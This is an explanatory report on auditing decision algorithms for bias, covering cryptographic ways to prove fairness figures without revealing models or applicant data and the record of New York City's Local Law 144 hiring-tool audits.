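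The experiments started with a simple statistical model that the company would replace with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated selection-rate gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on student data. Both errors are larger than the experiments' half-point tolerance, so the estimate is not yet precise enough to approve an update without a new test. Other fairness measures can also change even if the selection-rate gap stays constant.

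For most lenders, the practical approach is to run the old and new versions on the same applications. Suppose the new version approves 20 people in group B whom the old one refused, and refuses 4 whom the old one approved. Group B's approval rate rises from 38 to 42 percent. The margin of error on that four-point rise is about 2.4 points, compared with 6.8 for two separate samples of 400 people. If decisions for group A don't change, the new impact ratio is 0.84, with an interval from about 0.73 to 0.97. The auditor can confirm that the update narrowed the gap but still can't certify that the ratio is at least 0.8, because the interval extends below that threshold.

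The lender should repeat the test after any change to the model, the threshold or the data that feed it, and at fixed intervals in case the mix of applicants changes. Between tests, decision logs can show whether the gap in approval rates between groups is widening. The lender may know the original audit set by the second test, so the auditor should add new cases and report the results for those cases separately.

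## Verifying fairness without revealing the model or the data

Most outside tests require someone to disclose information they have good reason to keep private. The lender doesn't want to open its model to an auditor because a competitor might learn from it. Applicants gave their details to get a loan and never agreed to tell an auditor their ethnic origin. If the lender keeps both secret and calculates the impact ratio itself, the public has no way to check the result.

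In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) argue that companies will never use a check that exposes their models and training data. They would lose a competitive advantage and, with data such as medical records, could break the law. Cryptography can help by letting the lender prove a fairness figure, or calculate it jointly with others, without revealing the inputs, though each method still requires trust in someone.

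### The tools and the trust they require

A commitment lets the lender fix its choice of model without revealing it. The lender feeds its model file and a long random number into a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the model from it, and the lender can't find a second model with the same fingerprint. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust the lender to leave the model unchanged between the audit and a later dispute. But a commitment doesn't show that the model is fair or that the lender uses it.

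Secure multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several parties' hidden data, can work by splitting each secret into parts. Suppose a lender and a regulator want to know how many of three applicants belong to group B. Each applicant writes 1 if they belong and 0 if they don't, then splits that value into two parts. The regulator gets a random number from 0 to 99, and the lender gets a number chosen so that the last two digits of the two parts' sum equal the applicant's value.

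| | Code | Part sent to the regulator | Part sent to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second applicant | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third applicant | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 24 | 78 |

The regulator and the lender exchange only their totals, 24 and 78, which sum to 102, so two applicants are in group B. Neither column alone reveals anything about any individual. Applicants have to trust the lender and the regulator not to combine the columns, much as LinkedIn's members have to trust two teams in one company. Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers takes more exchanges than adding them, which makes machine learning slow under this method.

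In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true. Suppose Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right half the time by luck, but the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ and never learns which one is red.

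A lender could similarly prove that it holds a model with a given fingerprint whose approval rates on a committed file differ by at most five points between groups. The verifier doesn't have to trust the lender's arithmetic but must still trust whoever supplied the file. Producing such a proof often takes orders of magnitude more computing than the calculation itself.

Trusted hardware is a sealed-off part of a processor, such as Intel's SGX. The lender and the auditor send in the model and the data, and the chip runs the audit out of sight of even the computer's owner, then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Users have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the sealed area. Park and colleagues proposed a fairness audit of this kind in 2022. Toreini and colleagues say this audit protects both the users and the model, but consider its need for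 special hardware a drawback.

### Counting applicants in public

Toreini and colleagues designed their own protocol, Fairness as a Service (FaaS), to run on ordinary computers. It publishes an encrypted row for every case, and anyone can compute the totals from these rows without learning any individual's details.

1. The lender describes each applicant by three yes/no answers: whether the person is in group B, would repay and was approved. This gives eight possible codes.

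| Code | Group | Would repay | Approved | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | A | No | No | 240 |
| 001 | A | No | Yes | 60 |
| 010 | A | Yes | No | 60 |
| 011 | A | Yes | Yes | 240 |
| 100 | B | No | No | 224 |
| 101 | B | No | Yes | 56 |
| 110 | B | Yes | No | 24 |
| 111 | B | Yes | Yes | 96 |

2. The lender gives each code a number p. The first code gets 1, the second 2¹⁰, the third 2²⁰, and so on up to 2⁷⁰. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and there are only 1,000 applicants, adding up the numbers keeps the eight totals apart, as the columns for units and tens do in ordinary addition.
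3. The lender picks a secret random number xᵢ for each row i and encrypts the row as

Cᵢ = g^(xᵢyᵢ) × g^(pᵢ), where yᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ₋₁) − (xᵢ₊₁ + … + xₙ).

Here g is a public number, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Anyone can calculate g^x from x, but recovering a large random x from g^x is infeasible.

4. The lender attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the row contains one of the eight permitted numbers, without revealing which. This stops it from posting one row that counts as 20 approvals.
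5. An auditing service checks the signature and the proofs, then posts the rows on a public "fairness board".
6. Anyone can multiply all the rows together. The secret numbers cancel out, because the products xᵢyᵢ always add up to zero. With three rows and secrets of 2, 3 and 5, for example, the values of y are −8, −3 and 5, and the products are −16, −9 and 25. What remains is g^S, where

S = 240 + 60×2¹⁰ + 60×2²⁰ + 240×2³⁰ + 224×2⁴⁰ + 56×2⁵⁰ + 24×2⁶⁰ + 96×2⁷⁰.

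7. Finding the eight totals from g^S by trial would mean searching about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The lender therefore declares the totals, and anyone can check that they produce the same g^S.

A newspaper or a refused applicant can use the totals to calculate approval rates of 300/600 and 152/400, an impact ratio of 0.76, and a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups. The formulas in Toreini and colleagues' paper divide each count by the total number of cases. For the lender, this would give approval rates of 0.300 and 0.152 and a ratio of 0.51, so a verifier should divide by the size of each group instead.

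Multiplying only some of the rows doesn't work, because the secret numbers cancel only when every row is present. But anybody can copy the board, and if someone later solved the mathematical problem behind the encryption, they could read every row.

Toreini and colleagues' test on US health survey data took about 15 hours on a laptop for 3,166 cases. Preparing encrypted versions of all eight codes for every row took nearly 13 of those hours, and the lender can do this step before it trains the model. At the same rate, the lender's 1,000 applicants would take about five hours.

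The protocol's main weakness is that the lender enters the data. If it recorded eight refused applicants in group B as approved, the board would show 160 approvals and an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. Every proof would still be valid, because each false row would contain one of the eight permitted codes. Toreini and colleagues assume that a company taking part in a fairness audit has an incentive to behave ethically. That may be true of a company that volunteers, but a company that faces a fine for failing has a reason to cheat.

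*Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel, 2023) describes a second version of the protocol, in which volunteers use the model as ordinary customers and enter the data instead of the company. Each volunteer encrypts their group, the decision they should have received under a list of eligibility criteria, and the decision they did receive. The company can't falsify these rows, but the result depends on whether the volunteers report honestly, whether they resemble the company's applicants and whether the company can recognise them.

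The encryption takes each volunteer about 15 seconds on a laptop, and checking the proofs of 1,000 volunteers would take a server about an hour and a half. To make the totals easier to recover, the paper suggests splitting volunteers into batches of about 20. This weakens privacy, because if a batch contains only one member of group B, anyone who knows who that is can read that person's result from the totals.

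### Training and checking on hidden attributes

In the first version of FaaS, the lender still knows every applicant's group. *Blind Justice* hides it from the lender as well. Applicants split their protected attribute into two random-looking parts, as in the example above, and send one to the lender and one to the regulator. The lender and regulator can then use the same system to jointly train a fair model, certify it and check individual decisions.

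For training, applicants send the rest of their data to the lender. The lender's and regulator's computers then search for the model with the fewest errors, subject to

|Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × scoreᵢ| / n ≤ c,

where zᵢ is 1 if person i is in group B and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of these values and c is the tolerance. The left-hand side measures how closely group and score move together across n people. It stands in for the impact ratio, which is harder to optimise because it depends on which side of the threshold each score falls. A model that meets the limit can therefore still have an impact ratio below 0.8, and the regulator should calculate that separately.

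For certification, the regulator receives the applicants' other data, and the lender enters its model into the joint calculation. If the model meets the limit, the regulator gets the model's fingerprint but never sees the model. When a refused applicant complains, the two computers first check that the lender's model has the certified fingerprint and then recalculate the decision.

In tests on a laptop, certification took less than a second. Training took from one minute for 512 German credit records to 111 minutes for 65,536 police stops. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of an ordinary fair-training method. The hardest case was COMPAS, where the researchers imposed the fairness constraint on seven protected attributes at once. One of these attributes applied to only 10 people in the training data, and the model tended to give everybody a negative prediction, which satisfies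 the constraint but makes the model useless.

The method protects applicants only if the lender and the regulator follow the procedure and never combine their parts. The regulator can't stop the lender from using a different model, and can catch it only when someone challenges a decision that the certified model would have made differently. Applicants therefore need to know that they can complain. Hiding all the applicants' data, not just the protected attributes, roughly doubles the computing time. It also prevents the lender from exploring the data and the regulator from checking that the data are correct.

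*Blind Justice* works for one family of models and one kind of fairness limit. In 2021, Segal and colleagues proposed a more flexible certification scheme involving a company, a regulator and the company's customers. The regulator tests a finished model on encrypted, digitally certified data and issues a certificate if the model passes. Customers can later use multiparty computation to check that decisions about them came from the certified model. Toreini and colleagues object that only the regulator can confirm the fairness figure. Franzese and colleagues point out that running a secure computation with every customer is hard to scale, and that Segal and colleagues reported no running times.

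PrivFair, which Pentyala and colleagues released in 2022, is a software library for the simpler case where an investigator already has a test set with people's protected attributes. Multiparty computation applies the company's model to the investigator's data and reveals only the fairness measures. The company can't change the labels in a test set it doesn't control, which removes the main weakness of FaaS. But the investigator has to obtain the sensitive data lawfully, and the calculation doesn't show that the company uses the same model on its customers.

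### What to prove about a model

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover a model's training, a single decision, a long series of decisions or the model's parameters. Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree, or a random forest of such trees, with a particular fair algorithm. Franzese and colleagues object that a dishonest company could supply data on which fairness is easy to achieve. The proof would be correct, but the model could still treat real customers unfairly.

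*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a separate certificate of individual fairness. The certificate contains a distance ε. Anyone whose characteristics other than the protected attribute are within ε of the applicant's would receive the same decision, whatever their group. To find ε, the lender's software measures, for every possible value of the protected attribute, how far the applicant is from the nearest point at which the decision would change. ε is the smallest of these distances. The software uses a shortcut that can understate ε but never overstate it, because proving the exact distance would take too much computing.

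On 100 test cases from each of three datasets, FairProof gave lower values of ε to models that Yadav and colleagues had deliberately trained to be less fair. For a model of German credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and filled 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most eight units each, and the method may not be practical for very large ones. A refused applicant in group B would learn that similar people in group A would also be refused. The certificate doesn't show whether the lender approves the two groups at similar rates, and few applicants could judge whether an ε of 0.3 is good.

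Franzese and colleagues' own system, OATH, covers group fairness and continues to apply once the model is in use. The lender commits to a model, its approval thresholds and a set of test cases, then proves that the gap in approval rates between groups on those cases is within a public tolerance. The standard version sets a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. This may be unlawful for a lender, but the proof would also work with one threshold for everybody.

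When a customer applies, the customer and the lender exchange signed copies of the application and the decision, and the customer sends the auditor a fingerprint of both. This adds about a quarter of a second. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.

In the final stage, the lender proves to the auditor that the approval rates across all recorded decisions are within the tolerance. It also proves that a random sample of those decisions came from the committed model. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of customers. If one decision in 1,000 came from another model, 7,600 random checks would have a 99.95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the lender had made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. With only 1,000 applicants, the lender would have to check every decision.

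OATH closes two gaps in the other systems. A lender would fail the final stage if it had certified its model on unrepresentative cases, and would very probably fail if it used a different model for its customers. Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender, the auditor and the customers don't collude, that nobody creates fake customers and that applicants enter true information. The auditor learns some broad demographic statistics about the customers.

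### Proving fairness without a test set

Most of these proofs have to run the model on many cases, which takes a long time for a large network. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid this by calculating an upper limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and two sets of summary figures about the population. For each characteristic, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. If a simple scoring model (a logistic regression) gives characteristic i the weight wᵢ, then

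gap in average scores ≤ 0.25 × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + 0.5 × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ.

The first part reflects differences between the groups, and the second allows for differences within them. For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues apply a similar formula layer by layer, using the maximum factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a difference. Proving that this factor is correct takes up most of the computing time, even with the much faster method they devised.

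The system, FairZK, produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters and seven layers in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 115 days for a model with 42.5 million parameters. However, OATH proves how a model treated real customers, while FairZK proves a limit on how differently a model could score two groups.

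That limit is usually too high to be informative by itself. Suppose the lender's score uses only income, with a weight of 2. If the groups' average incomes differ by 0.4 and the furthest applicant is 3 away from the group average, the formula gives 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, even though the gap between average scores can never exceed 1. The problem is worse in neural networks because the slack multiplies from layer to layer. For one network trained on US income data, the real gap in selection rates was 0.007 and the proved limit was 54.79.

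Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design on the same population. They suggest adjusting it for a network's size or publishing reference scores for each design. In their tests, fairer models had lower scores, but the difference was sometimes small. One network had a real gap of 0.095, more than 13 times that of another network of the same design, but its score of 56.99 was only slightly higher.

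A lender could also improve its FairZK score without changing any decisions. If it approves everyone whose logistic score is above 0.5, dividing all the weights by ten moves each applicant's logistic score closer to 0.5 but keeps it on the same side. In the income example, the limit would fall from 3.2 to 0.32. A regulator that set a maximum FairZK score would also have to fix the scale of the weights.

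Because the method uses no test set, the lender can't tune its model to one. The summary figures can come from a census office, or from a private dataset whose owner proves that the figures are correct. But people who apply for loans may differ from the general population, in which case national figures would give the wrong limit for the lender.

### How the systems compare

Recent work has made it much faster to prove a simple gap in approval rates. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to US mortgage applications from 2022 and is meant to help banks meet supervisors' guidance on managing model risk. It splits 32,768 records into 32 batches and proves the gap for each one, which takes under four seconds per batch and about two minutes in total. The combined figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in data held back for comparison. The bank commits to its records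 before a one-time random number decides which ones enter a batch, making it harder for the bank to pick favourable cases. The paper also maps nine of the supervisors' requirements, including calibration and robustness, to statements that a bank could prove, but this part is only a proposal.

The figures in the table below come from different computers, models and datasets, so they show the scale of each task but can't be used to rank the systems. The figure for Confidential-PROFITT comes from Franzese and colleagues.

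| System | What it establishes | Reported cost | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaaS, Toreini and colleagues | Totals by group, outcome and decision | About 15 hours for 3,166 cases | That the owner entered true data |
| *Blind Justice* | A limit on the link between group and score | Under a second to certify, 1 to 111 minutes to train | That the lender and regulator follow the procedure and don't combine their data |
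| Confidential-PROFITT, Shamsabadi and colleagues | That the owner trained a tree-based model with a fair algorithm | 0.0005 seconds per decision, without proof of which model made it | That the training data resemble real customers |
| FairProof, Yadav and colleagues | The same decision for similar people, whatever their group | Roughly 1 to 4 minutes per decision for tiny networks | That the measure of similarity is sensible |
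| OATH, Franzese and colleagues | A gap within the tolerance on real decisions, nearly all from the committed model | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus 0.005 to 9.7 seconds per decision later | That the parties don't collude and customers enter true data |
| FairZK, Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap in average scores | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters | That the summary figures describe the applicants |
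| *ZK-SR117* | The gap in approval rates in sampled mortgage records | 32 proofs of under 4 seconds each | That the bank committed to true and complete records |

The lender has a small model and wants to prove one impact ratio, so computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. OATH suits the lender best because it covers the decisions that applicants actually receive. It also depends the most on other people, since customers need software that signs their applications and an auditor has to collect the fingerprints. FaaS needs no cooperation from customers and lets anyone check the result, but a dishonest lender can defeat it with eight false rows.

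### What no proof covers

A proof can establish that the impact ratio was 0.76 for 1,000 applicants, but it doesn't narrow the 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 0.88 for everyone else the lender will judge. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate based on test data the model's owner already knows may not hold for new cases, and recommends test data independent of both the model and its training data. An outsider reading a certificate should therefore check who chose the test cases and whether the lender had committed to its model before seeing them.

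Encryption also does not correct mistakes in the data. The lender has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, and it may have guessed their groups from names and addresses. In an ordinary audit, the auditor could notice an implausible row and trace it to the original application, but only the company can do this when the rows are hidden.

A partial remedy is to have the lender reveal a random sample of rows, with those applicants' consent, so that an auditor can compare them with the original applications. The sample has to be large, because if eight of the 1,000 rows were false, checking 50 at random would find at least one of them only about a third of the time. If the lender had to identify the 160 rows it had recorded as approvals in group B, and the auditor checked 50 of those, the chance of finding one would be about 95 percent.

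The lender could also choose which measure to prove. It could truthfully prove that its model satisfies equalised odds exactly and never mention the impact ratio. Because a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else, outsiders couldn't calculate that ratio. FaaS is better here because its eight totals let anyone calculate several measures. A regulator that accepts narrower proofs should therefore choose the measure itself. Even then, a proof that the gap is too large wouldn't reveal the cause, so the regulator would need an ordinary investigation to find it.

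A proof also covers only decisions that pass through the system. The lender could turn people away at a branch before they apply, or let loan officers overrule the model, and a proof about the model would still be true. In a system like OATH, customers should therefore record the decision stated in the letter they receive, which may differ from the model's output. If a loan officer overruled the model, the check against the committed model could fail, and the lender would have to explain why.

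## What New York City's mandatory bias audits have shown

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require that commercial hiring software be audited for bias and the results published, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. This is much less than proving that the software is free of racial and gender bias, which some news reports said the law required.

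### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, ranking, category or recommendation. A city rule narrows this to tools whose output the employer uses alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or allows to override other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. A tool that only picks people for interviews can be covered. But if an employer gives a tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's rating, the tool can fall outside the law even though it scores every applicant.

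To count as independent, an auditor must have played no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. Because the rule doesn't cover who chooses or pays the auditor, companies can commission their own, which creates a conflict of interest.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. The auditor also counts the people whose sex or race is unknown, and may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

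The employer must post these figures on its website, along with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

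The law sets no pass mark. If the lender's 1,000 loan applicants had been job applicants, and A and B were ethnic groups, the company would have to publish the impact ratios of 0.76 for group B and 0.38 for women in group B, but it could keep using the tool. The rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the rule does not require the employer to stop using it. Such an employer could still be liable under discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces and under which applicants can sue.

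### Why the above-the-median rule can miss bias

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to pick a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio compares these shares instead of selection rates. In effect, the auditor assumes that the employer selects half of all applicants.

An employer with few vacancies selects far fewer applicants than the half who score above the median, and relative gaps between groups tend to widen towards the top of the scale. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, it selects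 about 6 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, and the ratio falls to about two-thirds.

*Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rule can even report perfect equality between groups with very different scores. In one of its examples, both groups have the same average score, but one group's scores vary more. Suppose the average is 50 points and the standard deviations are 5 and 15. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. With a cut-off of 60, the employer would select about 2 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. With a cut-off of 40, it would select about 98 percent of the first and 75 percent of the second.

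Filippi and colleagues also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them scores for 77,460 candidates from ten models, and its cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three comparisons, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median.

They propose measures that cover every possible cut-off, such as the average impact ratio or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These would catch more disparities, but they include cut-offs that no employer would choose. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can calculate the ratio there. For a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs, a chart of the impact ratio at each one would be more useful than a single figure.

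### Why so few audits are public

Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips had uncovered only five companies' results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later conducted the most thorough search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours on it and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law.

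Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". If an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool, has one but believes the law doesn't cover it, or is breaking the law. The small number of audits therefore neither proves widespread violations nor rules them out. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without any enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

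Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the narrow definition of a covered tool. They also link the lobbying to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

Published audits can also disappear. An employer needs a new audit each year to keep using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some companies or their auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

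### What the audits report

In 53 percent of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 13 audit reports and found that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios in them exceeded 0.8. Both findings could be right, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. For example, if an audit has 20 ratios, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent. This is only an illustration, since real ratios within an audit aren't independent and the two samples differ.

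Some low impact ratios come from very small groups. In another of the city's sample audits, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. In 41 percent of the low-ratio comparisons that Gerchick and colleagues found, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. The 53 percent figure is therefore a measure of warning signs, most of which need more data before anyone could call them discrimination.

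Many auditors also departed from the rule's instructions. More than half of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group. In 86 percent of audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it.

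### How missing answers change the result

In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several audits, there were far more of these applicants than people whose group was known. Auditors leave them out of the impact ratios, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. If x applicants are unknown and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies within these limits:

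selected/(applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applied + x).

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the women's published impact ratio is 0.80. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them instead, the rate would be 60/120, or 50 percent, and the ratio would be 1.0. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

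On this assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this milder assumption, 28 percent of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8.

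Neither percentage estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Both include ratios that were already below 0.8 and allow for the worst possible treatment of the unknown applicants. The 70 percent figure also assigns the same unknown applicants to each group in turn, though they can't belong to every group at once. But the calculation shows that in many audits with good results, a ratio could fall below 0.8 if the unknown applicants were counted.

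Employers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, though the law doesn't require them to. If the tool had selected 9 of the 20 in the example, and all 20 were women, the impact ratio would be 49/120 divided by 0.50, or 0.82.

### Random scores and other employers' data

An audit normally must use historical data from real hiring. The rule allows test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75 percent used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the source was unclear in the other 9 percent.

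Some of the test data had no connection to the tool's real behaviour. In some cases, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough of them every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data can mislead too, because an auditor may pool data from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data before relying on such an audit, but the rule sets no minimum share. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. In the pooled data, it selects 100 of 200 people of each sex. Both employers could publish an impact ratio of 1, although each has a ratio of 0.67 for one sex.

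Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include some results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers could legitimately explain this, but the reports didn't make clear whether it did.

Companies and auditors sometimes drew confident conclusions from such data. One dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

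In interviews, auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much room for interpretation that a dishonest company could pick favourable data and still comply.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the department hadn't received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga also said that it had no special expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

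In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. State auditors had called 311, the city's information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The line misrouted 75 percent of these calls, which never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 311 told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

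The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department hadn't consistently used the technical help available from the city's technology office, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

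Even the Comptroller's figure leaves out employers that used a covered tool and published no audit, which may be the most common violation. The department took the 32 names from lists of companies known to have published an audit, so neither review could have found such an employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations state auditors had found. These details come from Timko and Schmidt's post for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

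### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. The first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. By the autumn, AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

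These changes address the lack of resources and expertise that Mayuga described. But the department doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper, and the Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

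### Which problems a better law could fix

Much of what went wrong in New York comes from how the city wrote and enforced this law, so it need not happen elsewhere. The middle column of the table draws on changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The right-hand column shows what would stay uncertain even if a city adopted them.

| Problem in New York | Change that would help | What would stay uncertain |
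|---|---|---|
| Many employers publish nothing | Make employers register an audit before they use a tool | Which unregistered employers use one, unless the city inspects them |
| The median stands in for the real cut-off | Report impact ratios at the cut-offs employers use | Whether recruiters choose fairly among those above the cut-off |
| Pooled data hide each employer's results | Explain where the data came from and how the auditor combined them | The true ratio at a small employer, where chance has a large effect |
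| Race or sex is unknown for many applicants | Publish the range of possible ratios and the outcomes of unknown applicants | The exact ratio, unless more people answer |
| Audits cover only race and sex | Add age, disability, pregnancy and other characteristics | Results for groups that are small or that people prefer not to disclose |
| Old audits vanish | Keep every version in a public archive, in a standard format | How the tool behaves after its next update |

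Employers' incentives matter as much as the content of the audit. Publishing a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants possible evidence for a lawsuit, while employers that publish nothing have so far run little risk of a fine. Better statistics wouldn't change these incentives, but registration and regular inspections could, by making it riskier not to publish.

Whether the audits should have a pass mark is harder to judge. A pass mark would give them consequences, and Gerchick and colleagues want clear guidelines for turning results into an overall verdict. But if a tool had to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, companies would have a stronger reason to choose favorable data, and the present rule gives them many ways to do so. A city would need to tighten its rules on data before setting a pass mark.

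### The case that the disclosures were useful

Without the law, most of these figures would probably have stayed private. Companies published at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the audits, perhaps partly because a low ratio carried no automatic penalty. These low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, so the requirement to report those comparisons separately exposed disparities that an audit by sex alone would have missed.

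Publication also let others check the auditors. The department added the requirement to count applicants of unknown race or sex after public comments on an earlier draft, and Gerchick and colleagues needed that count to calculate their ranges. They have released their data and code so other researchers can add later audits. Because the 32 companies' reports were public, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed.

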